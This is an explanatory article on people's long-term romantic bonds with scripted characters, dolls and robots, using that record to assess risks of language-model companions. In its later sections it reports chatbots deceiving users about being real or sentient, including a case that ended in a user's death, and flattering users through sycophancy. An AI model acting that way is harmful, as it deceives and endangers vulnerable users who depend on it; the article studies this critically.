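# What long-term virtual partner users reveal about companion AI risks

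## What is a virtual partner?

A virtual partner is a character that exists only in software or fiction and that a person treats as a romantic partner over months or years. The character may come from a video game, a cartoon, a bedside device or a chat application. It becomes a partner through the person's conduct, which can include saying goodnight to it, buying it presents, calling it a wife or a boyfriend, and continuing to do so long after the novelty has gone. In 2015 Time reported on a Japanese man, Masano, who had been dating Rinko, a character in a Nintendo game, since 2009. He said he only wanted someone to say good morning and goodnight to. *Japan's Emerging Emotional Tech* (White and Galbraith, 2019) describes the writer Tōru Honda's long-term relationship with a "two-dimensional" character whom he calls his wife. Honda doesn't need a game to sustain the relationship, and he accepts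 that many other people love the same character.

For most of the history of virtual partners, human writers wrote everything the character said. A virtual partner of this kind is a scripted partner, and its user can only choose among lines that already exist. A language-model companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend or partner, and a language model generates each reply during the conversation. These companions have spread quickly. *How Deep is Your Love?* (Čupková, Masure and Pandelakis, 2026) cites an estimate of 29 million active users for dating-themed chatbots in late 2025. Few of those users can have had such a companion for long, whereas some people have lived with a scripted partner for a decade or more. The experience of these long-term users is therefore the longest available record of what happens when someone loves a piece of software, though scripted partners could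 do much less than language-model companions.

Psychologists and media scholars use the term "parasocial relationship" for a one-sided bond with a performer or character who cannot know the person who feels it, such as a viewer's attachment to a television presenter. Most parasocial relationships are not romantic and involve no pretence of living together, so a virtual partner is an unusual case. The term fits scripted partners well but language-model companions less well, because a language model takes in what its user writes and responds to it.

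### How a scripted partner works

Many scripted partners come from dating simulations, games in which the player courts a character through choices. Japanese studios have made them since the 1980s. Those with female characters, mostly for male players, are called bishōjo ("beautiful girl") games, and those for women are called otome ("maiden") games. Koike, Loughnan and colleagues (2020) point out in *What factors attract people to play romantic video games?* that the romance need not be sexual.

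In *Bishōjo Games*, Galbraith (2011) describes how these games usually work. The player sees the world through the eyes of a protagonist who rarely appears on screen. An episode opens with a still background, such as a classroom or a street, and text that describes the situation. A character then appears in one of a few stock poses, and the player reads her lines while a recording of an actor's voice plays. At certain points the text stops and the player picks a reply from a short menu. The character reacts, and the story continues to the next episode.

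In some of the games that Galbraith discusses, the first menu appears after an hour or more, and the whole story contains fewer than ten. The options are simple. In an example from otome games in Giard's *Love for a handsome man requires a lot of friends*, a male character hugs the heroine, and the player decides whether she should push him away, resist him or give in.

In many of these games, each reply the player picks from a menu adds or subtracts affection points for a character, and the total determines how the story ends. Suppose a game has ten menus with three replies each, worth two points, no points and minus one point, and the character declares her love if the total reaches 12. A player who picks the best reply seven times and the neutral one three times scores 14 and hears the declaration, while a player who picks the best reply five times, the neutral one three times and the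 worst one twice scores 8 and does not. There are 3^10, or 59,049, routes through those ten menus, but the writers need only a few endings because the ending depends only on the total. Other games don't use points and instead let a particular reply open one branch of the story and close another. Some also make the player manage a schedule. In *Tokimeki Memorial*, which Konami released in 1994, the player has three years of fictional high school to divide between going on dates and getting better at schoolwork and sport.

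Most games have several characters to court and several endings, so players replay them to see every branch. Rejection becomes a mistake that the player can correct by reloading and trying another answer. Koike and colleagues observe that the games contain a path to winning every partner.

However, the story normally ends with the declaration of love. Someone who wants a lasting partner can then only continue the relationship by replaying old scenes, using their imagination or buying merchandise. Galbraith notes that figures, "hugging pillows" and similar goods extend people's interactions with a favourite character.

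### LovePlus, a game without an ending

Konami removed the usual stopping point from the dating game with LovePlus, which it released for the Nintendo DS, a handheld console, on 3 September 2009 for 5,800 yen. In Konami's account, published in the Japan Game Awards' *LOVEPLUS* (2010), the player meets three girls at high school, one of them eventually announces her love, and "then the real story begins." Galbraith calls the two halves "friend mode", which follows the standard pattern of menus and courtship, and "lover mode", which is open-ended. In lover mode, the player earns points that let him ask his girlfriend on a date, which he arranges for a set day and time.

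Kotaku's *Love Plus Has Your Virtual Girlfriend Experience Covered* reported before the game's release that LovePlus runs on a real-time clock and has no actual ending. A date set for Saturday afternoon happens when it is Saturday afternoon in real life. The hour and the season also affect which events occur, according to Siliconera's *Experience Virtual Love 24/7 With Love Plus*, and the calendar includes Christmas and Valentine's Day. On an ordinary day the couple can walk to school together, study or exchange messages. The player can touch the girl's image with a stylus, speak to her through the console's microphone and decide what she should call him.

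The Japan Media Arts Festival's *LOVEPLUS* entry describes a girlfriend whose personality, hairstyle and fashion sense change to suit the player's preferences. A scripted character can therefore treat players differently, but the program selects what she says and does from a stock that people have already written and recorded. For LovePlus, Kotaku put that stock at more than 5,000 scripts, 150 illustrated events and 25,000 voice expressions. That is a lot for a handheld game, but a player who heard fifty new recordings a day would run out in 500 days. Konami released expanded versions in 2010, 2012 and 2014, but a man in his sixth year with Rinko must still have heard many of her lines repeatedly.

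This makes LovePlus unusually useful for thinking about newer products. Language-model companions offer both an open-ended relationship and unscripted conversation, while LovePlus offered only the relationship. If a benefit or harm appears among LovePlus players, unscripted conversation can't be necessary for it, and daily routine, a familiar voice and the user's own imagination become likelier explanations.

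### What a language model does

A language model is a program that predicts which piece of text is likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well. To reply, the program uses the conversation so far to assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Further training makes the replies read like helpful or friendly conversation. To turn such a model into a companion, a company typically places a description of a character before the conversation, which makes the model likely to produce what that character would say. The company may also store facts about the user and insert them into later conversations, so the companion can ask about last week's job interview. No writer sees the reply before the user does,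 and the same message can get a different reply the next day.

Chatbots are much older than this technique. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a therapist, followed rules its programmer had written. Dating simulations developed in Japan during the 1980s and early 1990s, and *Tokimeki Memorial* had sold 1.1 million copies by 1996. LovePlus followed in 2009. Luka launched Replika, a chatbot companion for phones, in 2017. Early Replika took some replies from scripts and others from a model, and it later relied far more on generated text. By 2019, Gatebox was selling a glass capsule that projected a small animated character for its owner to live with. Character AI, which offers a large catalogue of invented personalities to talk to, arrived in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The market then grew quickly. When Čupková and colleagues looked for "AI girlfriends" to test in January 2025,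 their initial list had 51 applications.

Virtual partners are better divided by kind of product, scripted or built on a language model, than by whether a study took place before or after 2022. Studios still make scripted romance games, and researchers surveyed many of their players after ChatGPT appeared. A woman who plays an otome game today has a scripted partner if writers wrote all his lines, while someone who talked to Replika in 2021 was already using a language model. Early Replika falls on the boundary between the two kinds, so findings about its first users don't fit cleanly into either.

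### How common such feelings are

LovePlus had sold more than 200,000 copies by June 2010, according to Metropolis' *Loveplus* (2010). Galbraith estimates that Japan had 200,000 to 300,000 devoted players, mostly men, who regularly bought erotic games for the personal computer, a category that includes many dating simulations. Neither figure is a good measure of how many people had a virtual partner, because players of dating simulations usually win one character and then start again with the next rather than settling down with one.

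Japan's national survey of adolescent sexual behaviour provides a better measure of feelings. The Japanese Association for Sex Education has run it roughly every six years since 1974. *Overview of the Eighth National Survey of Adolescent Sexual Behaviour* (Katase and Hayashi, 2018) describes the eighth round, in which researchers questioned 12,925 people between June and December 2017: 4,449 junior high school pupils, 4,282 high school pupils and 4,194 university students. Of these, 13% to 17% had had romantic feelings for a character in a game or an anime (a Japanese animated film or series).

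That is a substantial minority, but it is smaller than the share with some dating experience, even in the youngest group, where Katase and Hayashi report 27.0% for boys and 29.2% for girls. About seven in ten university students had been on a date. The survey sampled ordinary schools and universities, so it is much better evidence of how common these feelings are than a poll of game players or fan forum members would be.

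The 13% to 17% figure covers anyone who has ever had romantic feelings for a fictional character, so it does not measure how many people have long-term virtual partners. It includes both a fourteen-year-old who had a crush on an anime hero for two weeks and a student who has regarded a character as her boyfriend since childhood. Researchers use the narrower term fictophilia for strong and lasting love or desire for a fictional character, and some people who feel it call themselves fictosexual. Even fictophilia is a partnership only if the person also treats the character as a partner day after day.

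The figure is not an upper limit for the whole population either, because the survey covered only people in education. Masano and Honda are adults, and the sample would not have included an adult who bought LovePlus at thirty. The figure is also getting old. Katase and Hayashi explain that the surveys are six years apart because the population of junior high and high school pupils turns over completely in that time. By 2023, even the youngest pupils of 2017 were leaving high school or had already left. The Japanese Association for Sex Education surveyed about 13,000 more pupils and students that year for its *White Paper on Young People's Sexuality* (2025).

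## How do people live with scripted partners for years?

Most of the evidence on how people live with a scripted partner over the long term comes from two anthropologists who spent years among players in Japan. Agnès Giard studied women who play otome games, and Patrick Galbraith studied men who play bishōjo games. School surveys can show how many students have fallen for a character, but not what they do with that partner over the next ten years.

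Over four years from 2016, Giard analysed the games' stories, watched women play and carried out fifty interviews with the games' scriptwriters, artists and marketing managers and with women who love the characters. Only about a dozen players took part. Twelve women also answered her Twitter questionnaire about the "altars" that some fans keep for a character. In *New Book : Artificial Love in Japan*, Giard (2025) announced a book based on eight years of research, in which she argues that recession has left a growing share of Japanese people single and that a market in imaginary romance has grown as a result.

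### Sharing him with other women

Otome players often go by the name yume-joshi, Japanese for "dream girls", because they imagine themselves in a relationship with a fictional man. Thousands of other women may love the same man. Chika, a 29-year-old player in Tokyo, told Giard that women deal with this difficulty in three ways.

Some women regard the character as theirs alone. They block rivals on social media and stay away from fan events because they can't bear to see another woman wearing his badge. Others welcome sharing him and treat a woman who loves the same character as a sister. Women between these two positions believe that each of them has her own version of him. Chika compared this to friends who go to a pet shop for poodles and each go home with a different dog. Sachi, a 35-year-old in Osaka who loves Taiga Kogami from the *King of Prism* franchise, preferred the image of one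 moon reflected in many lakes.

It isn't clear which attitude is most common. Chika thought most women welcome sharing, while Giard places most of them in the intermediate group, and neither gives a count. The women customarily say "my" before the character's name to show that they aren't claiming anyone else's version. This doesn't always prevent conflict. When Akihiko Kondo married the virtual singer Hatsune Miku in 2018, he specified that he was marrying only the Miku "from my home", but strangers still accused him of taking theirs.

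Women also hold weddings. Chon, a 23-year-old from Tokyo, went to one on 25 June 2017 in a rented chapel in Ikebukuro, a Tokyo district popular with female fans. The groom, Kento Fuwa from the game *Tokimeki Restaurant*, was a life-size cardboard panel in a tuxedo. Twenty brides ate cake together for an hour, then went in to see him one at a time. Each had less than a minute, enough for two photographs, which the women took for one another. Attending cost 7,000 yen. The organisers also sold a private wedding for one bride at 100,000 yen, and Chon suspected that a woman who objected to sharing him had bought it.

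Other women rent a chapel themselves and invite friends. Sachi saw no point in marrying alone because, as Giard explains, neither the law nor most families will recognise the couple, which leaves only the guests to do so.

In November 2017 Gatebox, the maker of the glass capsule with an animated character inside, offered a registration form for anyone who wanted to record a union with a two-dimensional character (Sherman, 2017, *Virtual Home Robot Developer Lets You Marry 2D Characters on Paper*). According to Kotaku, the form asked how the couple had met and where the proposal had taken place, and the Japanese state does not recognise it. Sachi told Giard that she was one of 3,708 people who received a certificate. *Sexuality and Affection in the Time of Technological Innovation* (Aoki and Kimura, 2021) describes all 3,708 applicants as fans of Hatsune Miku, but that can't be right if Sachi's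 certificate names Taiga Kogami. The figure only shows how many people filled in a form. Some of them may have done it as a joke, and many people with a long-term virtual partner may never have heard of it.

In daily life, women arrange a character's pictures on an altar at home, celebrate his birthday, and use perfume or clothes to give him a presence in the room. Of the twelve who answered the questionnaire, six were single and lived with their parents, and two were married with children. So a scripted partner doesn't have to replace a husband, but a sample of twelve volunteers isn't enough to estimate how often he does.

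### Romance that depends on friends

Otome games for phones often make it very hard to win the man without help from other players. In *Wolf Toxic*, Giard explains, a player keeps a list of about fifty friends who send her energy points every day. She thanks them one by one, which takes about seven minutes and earns up to 500 units of the game's money. A beret costs 4,000 units and adds 50 "seduction points". These help her pass "bridal training" tests, which earn the "elegance points" that open the last episodes of the love story. The normal ending requires 30,000 of these points and the better one 40,000.

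She can also earn elegance points in duels, where she chooses a weaker opponent and a strong friend to fight beside her. A win earns 50 points and a loss 25, and a day of duels earns about 800. At that rate, she would need fifty days to reach the better ending through duels alone. Many games let her pay to skip such chores, but the players Giard met considered that a fake victory. Chika said, "the more hardships, the stronger feelings."

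The cooperation continues outside the game because of how companies sell merchandise. They sell much of it as "blind goods", sealed packets that each contain a random item from a series. Suppose a series has eight equally common badges, one for each character. A woman who wants one particular man will need eight packets on average, and she has a 13% chance of still not having him after fifteen. By then she owns many badges of other men, so she looks for someone who wants them. Fans trade in a small park in Ikebukuro, and at Animate Girl Festival, a fair that attracts up to 100,000 visitors, the trading area takes up a quarter of the floor. Women carry bags with a clear window full of badges, so strangers can see whom they love and what they might swap.

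Kenta Fujiwara, the marketing manager of the otome studio Cybird, told Giard in November 2018 that random packets were an "unstoppable way for the producer to increase sales". He acknowledged that they frustrate collectors into buying again. He also said that women enjoy the trading because it brings them together, which may be true, but he has a commercial interest in believing it.

Rankings bring in money too. Many phone games rank players by how charming their avatars are and give the top three crowns. Players also get a new short story every two weeks, with limited-time outfits. Chika had heard of single garments costing 100,000 yen (about 870 US dollars), which Giard considers exceptional, but spending 8,000 yen (about 70 dollars) during one event was not unusual. A player who did that at every event would spend 208,000 yen a year, the price of about 36 copies of LovePlus. Only a survey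 can show how many players come near that. Konami sold each copy of LovePlus once, while the maker of a phone game earns more the longer a woman stays in love and competes.

Giard writes that without other fans, love for a character would be "a shameful and solitary passion", and would not even be intense or rewarding. Her argument starts with the stigma against single people, whom Japanese politicians and media blame for the falling birth rate. One member of parliament, Mio Sugita, called childless people unproductive in 2018. A woman who prefers a fictional man therefore gets little approval from outside, so she gets it from other players. A public relations officer at Cybird told Giard that until 2017, women put privacy filters on their phones so that nobody on the train could see the game.

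The part about shame is convincing, but the part about intensity is much less so, because Giard's material includes women who refuse to share. They avoid other fans and, by Chika's account, are the most possessive lovers. Friends seem to make the love respectable and more fun, but some people manage without them. The friendships may also be slight. Giard observes that a nod between two strangers with the same badge can make both feel less lonely, which is a comfort but is unlikely to help much in a crisis.

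### Men who police one another

For *The Ethics of Affect* (2021), Galbraith did fieldwork between April 2014 and August 2015, mostly in Akihabara, a Tokyo district with a dense cluster of game shops. In an interview about the book, also titled *The Ethics of Affect* (Stockholm University Press), he recalls starting fieldwork there in 2004. He played the games that players recommended and discussed his choices with them. He also visited studios, went to trade events and dozens of all-night raves, and interviewed politicians and activists who wanted tighter regulation.

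His main guide was Ataru, a software engineer in his early thirties whose flat he often stayed in. Ataru had played his first romance game in 1996, at about twelve, and had played nearly every title in the annual top tens from 2003 onwards. He also dated women. His eighteen-year attachment was to "cute girl" characters in general, while other men came closer to having a single virtual partner. They called one character their wife and brought a body pillow printed with her picture to raves, where some danced with it.

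Most of these games contain explicit sex. Some depict rape, and many of the heroines look underage. The politician Masatada Tsuchiya told Galbraith that men who see such images repeatedly lose their inhibitions, and that some will attack children. He cited a news report about a 2011 murder as support. Galbraith also challenges the American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who argued that consumers of pornography eventually want to act it out.

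Galbraith answers that players constantly draw a line between characters and people and correct anyone who blurs it. He calls this an ethics of moe, the Japanese word for an emotional response to fictional characters. His best example comes from an event for players and studios on 11 February 2015, attended by about fifty people. A designer whose characters look like young girls said that he sometimes went to primary schools to scout locations and photographed girls there. He may have been joking. The two hosts and the entire audience shouted him down, and one host pretended to call the police. When he later proposed a game openly about children, the same host told him that nobody would tolerate it. But nobody threw him out, and the audience later competed for his merchandise.

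Galbraith sees this as a group pulling one of its members back. The scene shows that the norm exists and that people enforce it in front of others, but not what anyone in the room does alone. Keeping such a man in the group might restrain him, or it might assure him that he is among friends whatever he says, and one evening isn't enough to tell which. At the raves, Galbraith never saw a man try to pick up a woman, and a woman who came regularly told him that she trusted the men. But signs in the club forbade such advances, so the men's restraint there is weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

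Two other arguments in the book don't depend on watching players. First, the critic Gō Sasakibara thinks the games can make men more careful. The player has to choose actions that hurt a character he has come to care about, and so learns that he can do harm. That is plausible for a reflective player like Sasakibara, but it would need testing on others. The second argument is based on crime statistics. Galbraith recounts that Japanese debates in the 1990s ended with the view that the figures did not link comics to sexual violence, and that lawmakers left drawings out of the 1999 child pornography law. National figures do count against a large effect, but an effect on a small number of men could easily go undetected in them. Shin'ichirō Harata, the legal scholar from whom Galbraith took the phrase "ethics of moe", is more cautious. He told Galbraith that nobody can rule out a connection with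 real abuse, and that this is why fans must keep drawing the line.

Galbraith's evidence is stronger on how much the company of other players can matter to men who consider themselves failures. When the music broke down at one rave, the young DJ began to talk about his life. He was in his fifth year at university with no job in sight, and he had borrowed 30,000 yen from his parents to get to the rave. Someone in the crowd shouted back his earlier "I love you!", and he finished his set to cheers. Another man, single and without steady work, told Galbraith that he had found friends by organising such nights. Jun Maeda, who writes some of the best-known tearful games, called moe "a reason to live" for people with insecure jobs and no family.

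The book also describes a man who did not find such support. In June 2008 Tomohiro Katō, a 25-year-old temporary worker who believed he could never have friends, killed seven people in Akihabara and wounded ten. Tōru Honda, the writer with the "two-dimensional" wife, said that he and Katō had been the same person until the age of 25. Honda thought their paths differed because he himself had found bishōjo games, fallen in love with the characters and shared that love with other men. Katō had made some attempts too, such as visiting a café with costumed waitresses and buying a CD with a character's voice on it. If the comparison means anything, it suggests that a character is not enough without other people. But the two men must have differed in many other ways, and Honda is not a neutral judge, since he has written books in praise of such love.

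### LovePlus, alone and in company

LovePlus gave its players fewer reasons to meet. TIME published portraits of several of them by the Swedish photographer Loulou d'Aki, who worked with the science writer Roland Fischer. One, a 48-year-old man, spent many nights alone in a one-bedroom flat with his console, talking to Manaka, his girlfriend of five years. Masano, in his sixth year with Rinko, found a virtual girlfriend a relief from his fear of failing with real women. When d'Aki asked the men what they wanted in a partner, they said someone who accepted them as they were. She had expected to hear about looks.

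These men had accepted living alone, but the portraits don't show whether LovePlus caused that or made it easier to bear. Some saw LovePlus as just a game. Others waited desperately for the next update, and a man named Kosaki gave up when Konami stopped updating the version he played. His case suggests that even a scripted partner needs some new content for the relationship to last.

Other players took their girlfriends out. In 2011, Galbraith described men who sprayed the console with women's perfume, bought it presents and insisted on paying for two at a resort. They could link two consoles so that the girlfriends "talked" to each other, usually about their boyfriends, while the men listened and chatted. Galbraith thinks that this was partly a joke for other fans, but that having witnesses strengthened the bond. Giard later heard a similar explanation from Sachi about weddings, though Galbraith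 was writing about men and a different game.

The harm in these accounts is mostly inferred, with one exception. *Marrying a Digital Creature in Japan* reports that a Japanese man narrowly avoided divorce in 2009 after his wife discovered his relationship with Nene, another of the three girls in LovePlus. A month later, a different man married Nene. The near-divorce is a clear case of displacement, at least in the wife's eyes, because she treated the time and feeling her husband spent on a game character as adultery. It also shows that a partner with pre-written lines can threaten a marriage within months, since the game had come out only that September.

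### Dolls and small robots

Aoki and Kimura studied two groups whose partners are physical objects. Between February and April 2020, they tried to reach Japanese owners of life-size sex dolls, known in Japan as love dolls. They got no replies from the people they contacted who ran doll blogs and social media pages. Then the head of a company that holds memorial services for dolls shared their questionnaire with her 2,525 Twitter followers, and ten men and two women answered.

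Only two of the twelve had bought a doll for sex, and seven said they did not have sex with it. Five had wanted a model for photographs or wigs. When Aoki and Kimura asked what the doll meant to them, four answered a partner or friend, and two a wife or family member. Seven believed it had a heart or soul. With so few answers, one more person would move any of these shares by several percentage points.

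They also visited Senji Nakajima, a married man in his sixties who had been interested in dolls for more than ten years. He bought his first after his employer moved him to another city, where he was lonely without his family. He said it had healed him, and that one of its advantages over a human partner was that it didn't talk. Conversation, which is most of what a language-model companion offers, was not the attraction for him. Nakajima was not a recluse either. He took his dolls on trips, organised gatherings for other owners and had recently begun to sell dolls.

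The other group owned Robohon, a small robot-shaped phone that Sharp sells as a talking assistant. Thirty-nine of the 656 members of a Facebook group replied. Twenty-five were women, and the largest share were in their fifties. Of the 37 who explained what the robot meant to them, 14 called it family, eight called it a partner, and three saw it as just a robot or a tool. Robohon is not a romantic product, and an owner who calls it a partner may simply mean a companion. Still, these were mostly middle-aged women in an owners' club, not the lonely young men newspapers usually describe.

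### The people whom fieldworkers don't meet

Giard and Galbraith saw things that no questionnaire would have asked about, such as the etiquette of saying "my" before a character's name. But they found their players at events, in shops and through friends, so they met people who were already willing to go out and talk about a character. That approach is likely to miss people like the possessive women Chika described, who avoid fan events, and the man who was alone with Manaka every night.

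Studies that recruit only at fan events could make people with scripted partners seem much less lonely than they are. Suppose 100 people have a scripted partner, and 20 of them go to fan events while 80 stay at home. If two of the 20 and 40 of the 80 are badly lonely, the true rate is 42%, but a researcher who recruits only at events would find 10%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Reporters may instead overstate loneliness, because a photograph of a lonely man with a console is more striking than one of friends swapping badges.

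People who quit are also hard to find, which matters most for judging long relationships. Suppose 100 people take up a virtual partner every year, and 90 lose interest after a year while ten carry on for ten years. At any moment there will be 90 short-term users and 100 long-term ones. A fieldworker who studied current users would conclude that more than half of these relationships last a decade, when only a tenth do. She would also hear mostly from people whom the arrangement suits, because the others have left.

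These studies briefly mention a few people who left such relationships, including Kosaki. Some of Nakajima's five dolls came from owners who could no longer keep them because of poor health or because they had married. Having a doll had evidently not prevented those who married from finding a human partner, but no one in this research followed up to ask how their years with the doll had affected them.

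## Do users believe their partner is real?

People who avoid fan events may still write about a character online, where they can remain anonymous. Karhulahti and Välisalo (2021), in *Fictosexuality, Fictoromance, and Fictophilia*, analysed 71 public discussions of lasting love or desire for fictional characters, containing 1,667 messages. The discussions took place in English between 2009 and 2018 on 28 forums, including general question boards, mental health forums, asexuality forums and fan sites.

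The two researchers grouped what people wrote under five themes: the conflict between knowing that a character is fictional and loving him anyway, the stigma of such love, activities such as drawing and daydreaming, the relation to asexuality, and the ways characters seem better than real people. They then read 24 newer discussions as a check and found no further themes.

Very few of the writers confused fiction with reality. One, who loved Monika, a character from a visual novel (a game told mostly in text), wrote that she had been a support when there was no one else. The same person knew that "it's all fake and scripted" but still begged for a miracle to make her real. Another wrote, "Knowing that he doesn't exist is agonizing." Karhulahti and Välisalo call this the fictophilic paradox. People know that the character is fictional, feel real love, and suffer because they can't be with the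 character as they could with a person. The love and the knowledge don't logically conflict, since a widow can also love someone she knows she will never meet again.

They contrast this with erotomania, a delusion in which someone believes that another person loves them. The forum writers sometimes imagined a character loving them back, but they knew they were imagining it.

This finding is less secure than it looks because Karhulahti and Välisalo searched for the terms "fictophilia", "fictosexual" and "fictoromance", and anyone who uses those words has already accepted that the beloved is fictional. A woman who sincerely believed that a cartoon character was in love with her would probably not describe herself that way, so the search could easily have missed her. But Galbraith reached a similar conclusion after years among players who corrected anyone who blurred the line between characters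 and people. Delusion is probably rare among people with scripted partners, though we can't tell from either study how rare it is.

### Shame, obsession and safety

Some forum writers described clear harm. One had loved a character from a comedy cartoon for years, could no longer concentrate at school, and said the obsession put "extreme stress" on a relationship. Another, who had been with a boyfriend for a year and a half, had tried for most of that time not to think about fictional characters. But the writer had recently spent almost two hours looking at pictures and videos of one, and felt nothing when kissing the boyfriend. Both cases look like displacement, although in the second the attraction to the boyfriend might have been weak anyway.

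Other writers thought a character had helped them. One, whose last relationship had ended nine months earlier, saw a crush on a game character as a bright spot in a bad period and a guide to what to look for in a person. Several looked back on such love as something they had learned from or grown out of. One reader fell for the heroine of C. J. Cherryh's novels, then for Cherryh herself, and wrote her a letter. Cherryh's friendly reply ended the crush, and the reader thought this was probably because it made her seem like a separate person.

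People often gave safety as a reason for preferring characters. A character can't reject or betray them, and they can't hurt the character either. Masano, the LovePlus player, found the same relief in Rinko.

Many said they were writing online because they were too embarrassed to tell anyone they knew. Some replies were unkind, and one commenter wondered whether such feelings were a symptom of schizophrenia. On general forums, people who had these feelings wrote only 23% of the comments, compared with 54% to 68% on other kinds of forum, so those who asked for advice on general forums heard mostly from people who didn't share their feelings. Karhulahti and Välisalo do not consider fictophilia a disorder, and neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists it. In *Can we fall in love with everything?*, Giard (2021) also questions the idea that bonds with non-humans are an aberration.

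The discussions usually began with someone asking whether their feelings were normal or healthy, or looking for others who shared them. Someone who has lived happily with a character for ten years has less reason to post. The forums therefore attract worried people, as fan events attract sociable ones, so they can't show what share of people with a scripted partner are harmed.

Language-model companions carry a stigma too, especially as romantic partners. In the *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, an international survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 54% of people found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, but only 17% found AI romantic partners acceptable.

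### Three separate beliefs

Someone who calls a partner "real" may mean that the partner exists, that it has feelings, or that the relationship is genuine. A person can hold any one of these beliefs without the others.

The first belief can be dangerous when a chatbot encourages it. Luria (2025), in *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design*, recalls a Reuters report about a cognitively impaired man who died after a fall on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real. The second belief doesn't require conversation, since most of Aoki and Kimura's doll owners held it about a silent doll, and none of them needed to believe the doll was human to do so.

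The third belief can be entirely about the user's side of the relationship. If a woman has celebrated a character's birthday every year since she was fifteen, those celebrations happened and her affection is real, whether or not he can return it. One member of the Reddit community examined in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) said, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him." That community bans discussion of whether AI is sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain, so its members can talk at length about their relationships without disclosing what they believe about their partner's mind.

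One can also argue that a bond with a chatbot is a relationship without assuming that the chatbot feels anything. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* applies relationship science, the psychology of close relationships, and concludes that people and chatbots influence each other and can hold varied conversations over long periods. It also finds limits to what chatbots can currently do for people. The case for calling the bond a relationship is weaker with scripted partners, because a player can influence a character only in ways the writers anticipated.

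In practice the three beliefs can be hard to separate. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) found that many users knew the AI was artificial and still described its care as genuine. The paper's questionnaire measures this, but one of its four dimensions, "emotional realism", also covers how willing people are to attribute consciousness to the AI. A high score on that dimension could come from a user who thinks the chatbot feels love or from one who only thinks the bond matters.

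### A partner that can argue the point

A language-model companion can respond to "do you love me?" whenever a user asks, while a scripted character can answer only if its writers foresaw the question. If the user objects that the companion is only a program, the language model can also produce a counterargument.

A virtual partner's statements about its feelings don't help the user find out whether it has any, because a company can set up a model to play a devoted girlfriend who declares her love, or train it to deny having feelings. Some companies encourage both the impression that their chatbot has feelings and the impression that it doesn't. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, points out that Replika's owners market it as an "empathetic friend" that cares, while a page on their website says it is not a sentient being.

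In *The fragility of AI companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 people who had close, mostly romantic relationships with chatbots. One woman, who thought ChatGPT was obliged to follow its code, asked it, "Why are you so determined to say that you chose me?" Another participant knew that the chatbot's words were "just the algorithm at work" and was moved to tears anyway. A third wondered whether she was talking to an intelligent being or to her own reflection. Zhang and Xie link this doubt to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.

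People on the fiction forums are hurt by being sure that the cartoon character they love can't love them back. Zhang and Xie's participants, by contrast, are often unsure whether their chatbot can, and keep looking for clues in its replies. They had used chatbots for six months on average, and their average age was 26, so the interviews can't show whether the doubt fades after several years.

Memory seems to make the partner more convincing. In the interviews for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), users usually began by stressing that their partner was virtual, but one later felt that "he truly exists" because he remembered her preferences. Romance may also change the chatbot's replies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three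 messages. Every user in that study had wrongly treated the chatbot as sentient, so the figure may be lower for other people.

### How many people think chatbots have feelings?

Surveys differ widely on how many people think AI is sentient or conscious. About 17% of Americans think some current AI is sentient, according to Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), compared with 18% in 2021, before ChatGPT. The share who saw AI as having emotions rose between 2021 and 2023, then fell to its earlier level by 2026. Yet Peters cites two recent surveys in which most participants attributed consciousness to ChatGPT.

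Part of the explanation must be that researchers ask different questions. In CIP's survey, 36.3% of people had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. This figure combines two experiences, and neither requires a lasting belief. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, reports that when CIP asked what had given them this impression, 49 participants agreed that the AI had slowly changed its tone and 45 that it had given the feedback they expected. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* covers people who use AI for social and emotional purposes, and 43% of them agreed that "AI understands me as a person". Someone could agree after getting good advice, without thinking that the AI feels anything.

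Even a direct statement such as "it's conscious" is ambiguous. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that might lie behind it. Some people may say it because they think an interviewer expects it, or to show loyalty to an online community. Others treat it as true only in their imagination, as people do with cartoon characters, and this may best describe how Tōru Honda talks about his "two-dimensional" wife. The stronger attitudes are half-belief, full belief and, at the extreme, delusion.

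These attitudes differ in whether people use the idea when they reason and make plans, and whether they keep it when they meet contrary evidence. A user may say that her companion gets lonely while she is at work. If she only enjoys the thought, she will go to work as usual, but if she turns down a job because of its longer hours, she probably believes it. Peters notes that behaviour can also suggest a belief that someone denies, as when a person who says chatbots aren't conscious feels guilty after insulting one. Most surveys record only what people say. Peters also reports that most experts see little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious, while some consider the evidence inconclusive.

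Heavy users of companion chatbots are more likely than heavy ChatGPT users to think that AI is sentient, but most don't. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 101 users of Replika and 101 of ChatGPT who had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Of the Replika users, 27.7% thought that some AI was already sentient, compared with 8.9% of the ChatGPT users. Because the sample is small, the true figure for heavy Replika users could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 36%. Replika users also reported much more love for their chatbot. In interviews, some people were deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities, which Manoli and colleagues call "bounded personhood". This is close to the fictophilic paradox, with a chatbot in place of a fictional character.

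The gap between the two groups doesn't prove that Replika changes what people believe. Its users were also more inclined to see human traits in machines generally, and such people may be more likely to download a companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a study in which users who wanted social connection anthropomorphised their chatbot more. To find out whether the chatbot itself has an effect, researchers have to randomly assign people to different kinds of chatbot.

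### What a month of warm conversation does

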